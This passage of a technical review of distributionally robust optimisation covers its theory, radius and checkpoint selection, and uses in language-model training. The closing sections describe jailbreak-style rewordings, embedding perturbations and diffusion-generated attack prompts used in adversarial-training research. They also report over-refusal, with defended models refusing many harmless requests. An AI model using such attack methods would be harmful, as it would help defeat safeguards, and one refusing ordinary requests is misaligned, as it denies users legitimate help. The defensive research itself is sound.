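$$V_s(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\big\{V(\theta')+\beta\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\big\},$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. If the gradient of $V_s$ at $\theta$ has length $g$, then there is a point within $g/(2\beta)$ of $\theta$ where $V$ itself has a gradient no longer than $g$. The theorem bounds the average squared gradient of $V_s$ by $4\beta$ times the adversary's shortfall from its best response, plus terms that shrink with more updates and more data. With $\beta=1$, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a gradient of length 0.2. Halving that gradient means cutting the shortfall to a quarter, which may take many more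 adversary steps.

Even with an exact best response, the learner has to take small steps. In the earlier example with losses $\theta^2$ on group A and $(1-\theta)^2$ on group B, the adversary's best response puts all its weight on the worse group. With a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ settles into alternating between 0.444 and 0.556, and the worst-group loss is 0.31 instead of the minimum of 0.25. With a step size of 0.01, $\theta$ alternates between 0.495 and 0.505, and the loss is 0.255.

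With simultaneous updates, both players take one gradient step at the same time, which takes much less computation. Kuhn and colleagues describe several methods that use only gradient steps and are guaranteed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations if the loss is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the adversary's. These methods return the average of the learner's choices over all rounds, not the last one. For neural networks the loss is not convex, so the average has no such guarantee.

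### Why the players can cycle

A game with one number per player shows why averaging matters. The learner chooses $x$ to make $xy$ small and the adversary chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. With step size $\eta$, simultaneous updates give

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring both equations and adding them gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2),$$

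so the players move further from the equilibrium at every step, however small $\eta$ is. While $y$ is positive, the learner lowers $x$. Once $x$ is negative, the adversary lowers $y$, and once $y$ is negative, the learner raises $x$ again. Starting from $x=1$ and $y=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, they circle the equilibrium about every 63 steps, and after 100 steps their distance from it has grown from 1 to 1.64.

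With $\eta=0.01$, the distance grows to about 1.65 after 10,000 steps, but the averages of $x$ and $y$ over those steps are both within 0.03 of zero.

A penalty on the adversary can also stop the cycling. If the payoff is $xy-\tfrac12y^2$ and $\eta=0.1$, simultaneous updates spiral inwards, and the distance to the origin shrinks by about 5% per step. If the adversary instead plays its exact best response, $y=x$, then $x$ shrinks by 10% per step. The KL penalty in RP-DRO may have a similar stabilising effect.

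### Giving the adversary extra steps

Michel and colleagues tested what happens when RP-DRO's adversary gets closer to its best response. They trained a linear classifier on an artificial problem with two domains, one of them severely under-represented. The adversary was either linear or a small network with two or four hidden units. They let it take extra gradient steps, up to 100, between the classifier's updates, and averaged the results over five runs. Accuracy on the worst domain fell as the adversary took more steps, and it fell most with the largest adversary.

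They had predicted this, because they think simultaneous updates work by stopping a large network before it can copy the KL adversary's weights.

If so, the trained adversary works *because* it doesn't solve the stated problem, which undermines the usual reason for using DRO, its guarantee. That guarantee holds only for the true maximum, $V(\theta)$, which a half-trained adversary doesn't reach. The model's robustness then depends partly on learning rates and step counts, and nobody knows how to translate those settings into a set of distributions.

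The results for the linear adversary don't fully fit this reading. Michel and colleagues describe this game as convex–concave, so any point where both players stop moving should be an equilibrium. With one step each, the players consistently reached the solution where both domains have the same accuracy, so simultaneous updates did solve the stated problem here. Training failed to converge with 100 adversary steps per classifier step, although this method is supposedly more exact. With the two-unit network, extra steps made training unstable and sometimes led to a worse local solution. Michel and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of simultaneous updates is stability.

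The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the adversary's strength from that of training stability. A stronger adversary changes its weights more after each update, so the classifier may need a smaller learning rate, as in the two-group example. A useful follow-up would lower that rate until training converges. If accuracy still fell as the adversary took more steps, the stated objective would be the cause.

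Whichever explanation is right, a designer can recover part of the guarantee after training. With the model frozen, the formula for the KL adversary gives the worst-case loss over all reweightings of a held-out sample within a chosen radius. This is an upper bound on the loss that any network adversary could cause on that sample within the same radius. The bound may be loose, because the KL adversary can also upweight noisy examples, but it holds however well training went.

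### Choosing the radius

There are three common ways to choose a radius: statistical coverage, cross-validation and knowledge of likely shifts.

For statistical coverage, the designer makes the radius large enough that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Kuhn and colleagues show that, with the same probability, the worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the true expected loss for every model at once. A Wasserstein ball around a sample can contain a continuous distribution, but an f-divergence ball can't, because it only reweights the sampled points. However, when there are many input variables, the Wasserstein radius needed for coverage shrinks very slowly as the data grow. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this rate can't be improved in general, and uses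 known causal relations between the variables to build a tighter set.

A less ambitious aim is to choose a radius that covers the expected loss rather than the whole distribution. The χ² adversary with radius $\rho/n$ adds about $\sqrt{2\rho s^2/n}$ to the average loss, where $s^2$ is the variance of the losses. For one fixed model and a large sample, adding 1.645 standard errors to the average gives an upper bound on the expected loss about 95% of the time, which corresponds to $\rho=1.35$. With 1,000 examples, the radius is 0.00135, which lets the adversary raise a group's share from 10% to about 11.6%. Covering a population made up entirely of that group would take a radius of 4.5, more than 3,000 times larger. A radius chosen this way protects against an unlucky sample but is far too small for most changes in the population.

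Cross-validation means training with several radii and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If these data come from the training distribution, the comparison favours the radius with the lowest average loss. In the two-group example, the average losses on 90:10 data were 0.09 with no adversary, 0.13 with a moderate one and 0.25 with a strong one, so cross-validation would choose no adversary. It can still select a useful amount of regularisation when the sample is small, but it loses the statistical guarantee. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that coverage of the true distribution doesn't follow when the designer picks the radius heuristically.

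Held-out data can also test the guarantee. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a purchasing problem in which each unit bought costs 1, each unit of shortage costs 20 and demand is at most 1. The method tries radii in increasing order and measures how often the predicted worst-case cost is at least the actual average cost on a batch of data. A large enough radius always passes, because buying one unit covers any demand at a cost of 1. The paper cautions that covering a batch's average is different from covering the population mean or containing the whole distribution.

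The radius can also vary with current conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error and uses the prediction as the radius. For the 90% quantile, the training loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the error exceeds the radius and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. A separate penalty keeps the radius from growing too large. Both methods learn from past errors, so they help only if future errors are similar.

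The third option is to set the radius from the changes the designer expects. Spreading all the weight evenly over a fraction $\alpha$ of the data gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$. A radius of $\log 10\approx2.3$ therefore covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the data. The designer has to guess the size of the smallest group that matters, and this method does not account for groups that are missing from the data.

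None of these methods can identify the distribution the model will be used on. In the two-group example, the best parameter is 0.1 if group B's share stays at 10%, 0.3 if it rises to 30% and 0.5 if it rises to 50%. The training data are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which will occur. Data from the new setting would help. In Wen and Yang's forecasting experiment, GAS-DRO did best with a budget of about 0.015, because smaller budgets kept the adversary too close to the training data and larger ones made the forecaster too cautious. Finding that value requires data from the shifted distributions.

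Tuning the radius can't fix a badly chosen ambiguity set. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* tested an objective that puts extra weight on the examples with the highest losses, without using groups in training. Of the 21 strengths tried, the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy still gave only 18.5% test accuracy on the worst group, compared with 89.9% on average.

### Choosing among saved models

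Training usually produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the designer has to choose one. The average validation loss is a poor guide, because DRO deliberately gives up some average performance. For P-DRO, Michel and colleagues (2021) score every saved model against every saved adversary. They choose

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta_i}\ \max_{\psi_j}\ \frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\frac{q_{\psi_j}(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y,\theta_i),$$

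where the sum is over the $n$ validation examples. The adversaries include the initial one, $\psi_0$, which gives every example a weight of 1. The rule excludes any adversary whose estimated KL divergence from the data exceeds $\log 10$.

Suppose training on the two-group example produced three models, and the saved adversaries gave group B a share of 10%, 30% or 60%.

| Model | Loss at 10% | Loss at 30% | Loss at 60% | Highest loss |
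|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| $\theta=0.4$ | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| $\theta=0.7$ | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The rule picks $\theta=0.4$, while choosing by average loss on the original data would give $\theta=0.1$. But the rule's choice depends on which adversaries were saved. If none of them had given B more than 20%, the highest losses would have been 0.17, 0.20 and 0.45, and the rule would also have picked $\theta=0.1$.

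Keeping every model takes a lot of memory, so a greedy version keeps only the best model so far and compares it with each new one. To compare two training runs, the rule pools the adversaries from both.

Michel and colleagues tested these stopping rules on BiasedSST.

| Stopping rule | Worst-group validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0.00 |
| Saved adversaries, no KL limit | 25.22 ± 13.01 |
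| Saved adversaries with KL limit | 31.30 ± 10.07 |
| Greedy version with KL limit | 32.17 ± 11.20 |
| Known groups | 50.95 ± 5.01 |

Stopping on average error lost whatever robustness the adversary had produced. The greedy rule recovered over 60% of what was possible with known groups, though results varied widely between runs. The score in the last row is somewhat inflated, because the same validation data was used to choose and score the model. The greedy rule may also do better than the table shows. The paper says these runs averaged P-DRO's normaliser over five batches, but the figures match its separate results for ten. With five, the greedy rule scored 44.74% and using known groups scored 50.43%.

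The selection rule mattered less when choosing P-DRO's other settings. Choosing them by average error gave 31.03%, by the saved adversaries with a KL limit 35.65%, and by known groups 38.26%, with standard deviations of 11 to 13 points.

Having group labels only on the validation data can make a large difference, even to a model trained without an adversary. The next table gives worst-group test accuracy (%) on the two collections of tweets when models and settings are chosen with and without those labels.

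| Method | FDCL18, without | FDCL18, with | DWMW17, without | DWMW17, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.57 | 34.07 | 53.19 | 53.15 |
| KL reweighting | 17.54 | 43.13 | 54.13 | 49.41 |
| P-DRO | 30.25 | 47.61 | 69.06 | 63.05 |

On FDCL18, labels raised ERM's score by 14.5 points and KL reweighting's by more than 25. On DWMW17, they didn't help ERM, and both DRO methods scored lower with them. Noise in the validation scores may explain the drop. If a group has 50 validation examples and the model's true accuracy on it is 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so choosing the checkpoint with the best score means choosing partly by chance.

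Later work supports this explanation. When there is plenty of validation data, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends tuning for the metric that matters, but its experiments suggest that with little data the overall loss is often more reliable than the worst group's loss. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that, with many groups, choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than using the single worst group.

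Most research on robust training still relies on group labels to select models. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites a drop of over 20% in worst-group accuracy when researchers selected models by average accuracy instead. When the groups are unknown, it falls back on worst-class accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method it compares uses group information to select the final model, including those designed to train without it.

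Group labels don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) infers the groups in its training data and tunes the training settings to lower the worst-group loss on validation data. The inferred groups were often wrong, but worst-group validation accuracy was much less affected.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* uses no true group labels, even to select the model. It divides each class into clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a mix of bell-shaped distributions, and uses the clusters as estimated groups. Every 10 updates, it measures the lowest accuracy among the estimated groups, and it uses this score to decide when to stop training and which model to keep. This is simpler than keeping a collection of adversaries, but it can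 miss a failing group whose members don't form a separate cluster.

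## Worst-case players in the training of language models

Most of the learners described so far have been fairly small classifiers or forecasters. A large language model is trained in several stages, and an adversary can act at any of them. In pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, the adversary can change the mix of text sources. In later stages, it can determine whose preferences count, which maths problems get more weight, or which harmful requests are used to train the model to refuse. The largest learner in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and none of the papers reports using its adversary to train a deployed model.

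### Topics in the pretraining text

Adding irrelevant text to the training data can make a language model worse. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a model on restaurant reviews and measured a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) of 32 on new reviews. When news made up 90% of the training text, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

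The adversary controls the proportions of ten topics, which a clustering algorithm finds in the text. As in CVaR, it can multiply a topic's share by at most a fixed factor, which was five in the main test.

News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, even for an ideal model, so an adversary that maximised the loss would mostly ask for more news. Oren and colleagues therefore use a form of regret. If $p_z$ is the true distribution of sentences on topic $z$, and $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution, the payoff for that topic is

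$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_z}\big[\log p_z(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

Because $p_z$ is unknown, they estimate the first term with a simple model for each topic that predicts each word from the previous one. Such a model overestimates the lowest achievable loss. If the error is the same for every topic, it adds a constant to every payoff and leaves the adversary's choice unchanged.

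When reviews made up 10% of the training text, the method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase the news text had caused. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training text. Both design choices mattered. When the adversary could reweight single sentences instead of topics, perplexity rose above 80 because the adversary gave more weight to garbled sentences. When the adversary maximised plain loss, the model concentrated almost entirely on news.

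### DoReMi and the mix of sources

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a similar game to design a training set instead of a robust model. They first train a small reference model on the default mix of sources. They then train a second small model, the proxy, against an adversary that controls the weight $\alpha_i$ of each source $i$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

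Here $L_i(\theta)$ is the proxy's average loss per token on source $i$, and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. The adversary updates its weights by exponentiated gradient, as in group DRO. Xie and colleagues then discard the proxy, average the adversary's weights over the whole run, and train a much larger model in the ordinary way on text mixed in those proportions.

The difference in losses, called excess loss, resembles regret. Like the regret estimates discussed earlier, it is too low on sources where the reference model does badly. Repeating the procedure with a reference model trained on the new mix can partly correct this.

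The main test of DoReMi used The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. Using two models of 280 million parameters, DoReMi raised the share of The Pile's main web source from 11% to 61% and reduced that of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average across five tasks than a baseline trained on the original mix. It also had lower perplexity on all 22 sources, including those whose share DoReMi had reduced. It reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two small models used 8% of the computation of a full 8-billion-parameter run, so matching the baseline took less than half the computation in total.

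These gains did not come from the robust model itself. The next table gives log-perplexity for models with one billion parameters.

| Model | Average over sources | Worst source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default mix | 1.87 | 1.94 |
| Proxy, trained against the adversary | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| Ordinary training, DoReMi's mix | 1.83 | 1.92 |

The proxy did worse than the baseline on every source, including the worst one, where its objective was meant to improve performance. Yet the adversary's averaged weights gave a better training mix than the default. The mix depended on the proxy's size, as a proxy with one billion parameters produced a mix weighted towards a different collection of web text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that mix had an average log-perplexity of 1.54, compared with 1.40 for the smaller proxy's mix and 1.64 for the default.

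### Equal sampling and the position in 2026

The Pile's default weights came from its creators' judgement, so beating them is a fairly easy test. Xie and colleagues also tested DoReMi on a collection of eight sources, against a baseline that sampled each source equally. One round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as this baseline. A second round did better, matching the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks themselves, though the overall effect was smaller than on The Pile.

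*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared DoReMi with equal sampling on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. The table shows the change in average perplexity relative to equal sampling, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Sources | DoReMi | Aioli |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | +5.30 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | −0.22 | −0.44 |
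| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | +6.90 | −0.20 |
| All seven sources | +0.70 | −0.24 |

DoReMi beat equal sampling in only three of the six cases, and when it did worse, the gap was much larger than when it did better. The comparison is slightly unfair because DoReMi's adversary targets the worst excess loss, while this test measures the average. But better average performance is also part of the argument for using DoReMi.

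Chen and colleagues trace the problem to an implicit assumption in DoReMi's updates that training on a source lowers the loss only on that source. Suppose code has the highest excess loss. An extra batch of code would lower the loss on code by 0.02 and leave the loss on web text unchanged, while an extra batch of web text would lower the loss on web text by 0.03 and on code by 0.01. The adversary would increase the weight on code, although the batch of web text would reduce the total loss twice as much.

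Aioli estimates how each data source affects the losses during training by briefly trying different mixes and measuring the loss on every source. It then gives more weight to the sources that lower the total loss fastest. Its second player, which sets these weights, therefore helps the learner, whereas a worst-case player would try to raise the loss. Aioli beat equal sampling in all six cases without any extra training runs, though only by 0.27 points on average.

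Some developers now choose a mix by training many small models on different mixes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of openly released models, describes using the results of such a "swarm" to choose the pretraining mix. *Olmix* (2026) finds that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. Its objective penalises KL divergence from the natural proportions, which limits how far the mix can move, as DRO does, but without an adversary. DoReMi needs only two small runs per round however many sources there are, but recent work such as *GEM* (2026) and *CausalMix* (2026) treats it as one of the older methods to compare new ones with.

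### Preferences that differ between groups

After pretraining, developers often train a model on human comparisons, in which someone has seen two answers to a prompt $x$ and preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns each comparison into a loss. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0$ the same probability before this stage. The margin

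$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, where $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

Averaging this loss favours whichever group supplied the most comparisons. In group-robust preference optimisation, the adversary controls the mix of groups, such as people from different countries:

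$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim P_g}\big[\log(1+e^{-\beta h})\big].$$

The KL form of DPO lets the adversary reweight single comparisons instead, and the Wasserstein form lets it alter the comparisons themselves.

An example with one prompt shows what each adversary does when preferences shift. Suppose 80% of the people in the training data prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and the other 20% prefer answer 2. Let $u$ be $\beta$ times the margin in favour of answer 1. Ordinary DPO minimises $0.8\log(1+e^{-u})+0.2\log(1+e^{u})$, which gives $u=\log4\approx1.39$. With the KL adversary at $\tau=1$, the problem becomes minimising $0.8e^{-u}+0.2e^{u}$, which gives $u=\log2\approx0.69$. The group adversary makes the two groups' losses equal, which happens at $u=0$. The last three columns of the table give the average loss if users later divide in the proportions shown.

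| Training | $u$ | 80:20 | 50:50 | 20:80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| KL adversary, $\tau=1$ | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Group adversary | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The robust methods do slightly worse if preferences stay the same and much better if they reverse. But $u=0$ means that the model's odds of giving one answer rather than the other are the same as before preference training. When two groups disagree, then, the group adversary cancels what the model would have learned from either of them instead of finding a compromise. It is more useful on prompts where the groups agree but the model performs badly for one of them.

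As with other noisy labels, the KL adversary treats the 20% the same way whether they reflect a minority view or careless clicks. A test under shifted preferences should therefore include both real disagreement and random errors.

### Maths problems grouped by difficulty

Developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), computes an advantage for each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at that problem from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

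*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* adds a second player to GRPO in two separate ways. Both first sort problems into ten bins by how often at least one of the model's eight attempts has recently succeeded. The lowest bin holds problems for which this rate is under 10%. Problems change bins as the model improves, so nobody has to label their difficulty.

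In Prompt-GDRO, the adversary sets the weight of each bin. It keeps a running score $S_b$ for bin $b$, updated as 88% of the old score plus 12% of the bin's latest average loss. It then multiplies the advantages of every problem in the bin by $e^{0.65S_b}$, capped at 15. The model still trains on the same problems, but those in high-scoring bins have more influence on its updates.

In Rollout-GDRO, the second player controls how many attempts the model makes at each problem in a bin, while the average stays at four. Extra attempts make the gradient less noisy. If $v_b$ measures the noise from a single attempt in bin $b$, the noise after $n_b$ attempts is about $v_b/n_b$, and the best allocation makes $n_b$ proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. With two equally common bins and $v_b$ equal to 1 and 9, the best choice is two attempts in the first and six in the second, which gives an average noise of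 1.0, compared with 1.25 for four attempts in each. The algorithm learns an allocation by trial and error rather than computing this formula, with a penalty on each attempt that rises when the average exceeds four.

The experiments trained Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 maths problems. The table gives pass@8, the percentage of test problems that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

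| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 (+9.74%) | 56.14 (+10.64%) |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 (+13.13%) | 62.27 (+10.59%) |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 (+8.96%) | 67.75 (+9.20%) |

Prompt-GDRO's gains are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, which may make every method look better than it is. All three methods used the same number of attempts, but Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO took longer to compute advantages. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this stage took 0.36 seconds per step with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO, compared with 0.04 for GRPO.

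### Worst-case robustness or a better curriculum?

These gains look more like the result of a good curriculum than of worst-case robustness. Rollout-GDRO's second player chooses the number of attempts to maximise the learner's objective within a budget, so it is not really an adversary.

The adversary in Prompt-GDRO shifted its weight towards bins 6 to 8, where the model usually solves a problem at least once in eight attempts, rather than concentrating on the problems where the model fails most. Its payoff depends on each bin's loss, and a high loss does not necessarily mean a high failure rate. The advantages for any one problem add up to zero, and if every attempt fails they are all zero. A problem the model never solves therefore adds almost nothing to its bin's loss, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

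The groups also change during training. Problems in the lowest bin have a success rate below 10% by definition, so training can empty that bin but cannot raise its success rate above 10%. A low worst-bin loss also does not guarantee good performance on any fixed type of problem, such as geometry.

The only direct test of worst-group performance is a small study on the MATH benchmark. Worst-group accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. These results are some evidence of robustness and suggest that the smoothed scores help. But the paper does not systematically test performance under distribution shift, and it leaves performance outside the training distribution to future work.

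A better experiment would compare Prompt-GDRO with a fixed rule that favours problems of medium difficulty, giving both the same number of attempts. If the rule did as well as Prompt-GDRO on the weakest of several fixed topics, the adversary would be unnecessary. Even then, a curriculum that raises pass@8 by five points or more would be useful.

### Reweighting hard adversarial examples

For harmful requests, the opponent is a real person who words a request so that the model complies when it should refuse. Searching over possible wordings during training is slow, so several methods instead perturb the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model) and train the model to refuse despite the perturbation. These methods average the loss over all requests.

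*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) presents WARDEN, a method in which one adversary perturbs each example and an added KL adversary reweights the perturbed examples. For each minibatch, the learner minimises the KL adversary's worst-case loss in the form given earlier. The coefficient on the divergence is now $\lambda+\kappa$, where $\lambda$ can change during training and the small constant $\kappa$ keeps the exponent from becoming too large.

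Zhang and colleagues mostly used a radius $\rho$ of around 0.1, with values ranging from 0.05 to 0.8. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise the weight of the hardest tenth of a batch to at most about 26%. One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ gradually, and another solves for it again at every step.

WARDEN was added to existing methods, including CAT and CAPO. CAPO treats a refusal as the preferred answer and minimises the squared gap between the margin $h$ and a fixed target, a loss related to the DPO loss. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. The table compares retrained baselines with the version of WARDEN that solves for $\lambda$. It shows the average success rate of four types of attack and the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered, both in per cent.

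| Model and method | Attacks, baseline | Attacks, WARDEN | Harmless, baseline | Harmless, WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 6.3 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

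The best result is for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where WARDEN halved the success rate of attacks and the model stayed almost as helpful. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN nearly halved the rate too, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests.

The smaller differences may be noise. The tests used only 40 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against a CAT version of Llama-3 released by its developers and 6.3% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' retrained copy, a much larger gap than WARDEN's improvement on the same model.

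The results depended heavily on how the method set the adversary's strength. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, a fixed $\lambda$ of 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% without reweighting. Radii well above 0.1 also did worse, probably because training concentrated on a few examples. Reweighting adds little computation, since finding $\lambda$ is a search over one number. The experiments took at least 1,162 GPU hours in total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting known examples does not guarantee protection against very different attacks.

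### Generating the prompts that a dataset lacks

A model may refuse a carefully optimised attack and still comply with a simple rewording that its training data did not include. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, address this with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which generates more prompts using a diffusion language model. Such a model can fill in missing text at any position, not only at the end, so given the kind of answer that a safe model should never produce, it can generate many natural prompts that might lead to that answer.

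For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tested them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best. They then trained the model to refuse these prompts, with CAT's perturbations added to the embeddings. Keeping the most harmful 1.6% is similar to CVaR, except that the selection happens once, before training. Unlike GAS-DRO's generator, this one does not adapt to the learner, so only the perturbations respond to changes in the model during training.

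The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on 100 other test behaviours. One of the five attacks also uses a diffusion language model to write its prompts. The last column shows how often the model complied with benign requests that look dangerous.

| Model and training | Diffusion attack | Best of the other four | Any attack | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no added defence | 98 | 99 | 100 | 66.0 |
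| CAT | 88 | 13 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 77 | 4 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 23 | 88 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 32 | 8 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no added defence | 99 | 98 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 92 | 14 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 75 | 5 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 14 | 5 | 18 | 46.4 |

MixAT, an earlier method, trains on a mixture of reworded prompts and perturbed embeddings. Models trained with DAT were much harder to break than those trained with MixAT or CAT. DAT combines generated prompts with perturbations, and the two complement each other. Llama-3 was still vulnerable to other attacks when trained only on generated prompts, and to generated prompts when trained only with perturbations.

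Nearly all of DAT's advantage, though, is against the diffusion attack. Against the other four attacks it was about as good as MixAT. Those four are the fairer test of protection against unexpected attacks, because DAT's training prompts came from the same kind of generator that the diffusion attack uses. All the defences also made the models refuse more benign requests. With DAT, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with such requests fell by 28 percentage points.

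The result depends on which prompts the model trains on, not only on how many. In separate tests on Llama-3 against the diffusion attack, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour blocked 78% of attacks, while training on the 16 least effective blocked 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour blocked 46%. The selection therefore matters at least as much as the generator, but it requires generating and scoring 100,000 prompts before training starts.

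Hu and colleagues also prove that if the absolute value of the loss never exceeds $M$, training on the generator's prompts instead of real ones changes the expected loss by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two. The theorem offers little practical assurance because nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ for real users' prompts, and keeping only the most effective prompts deliberately moves the training data away from the distribution that the theorem describes.
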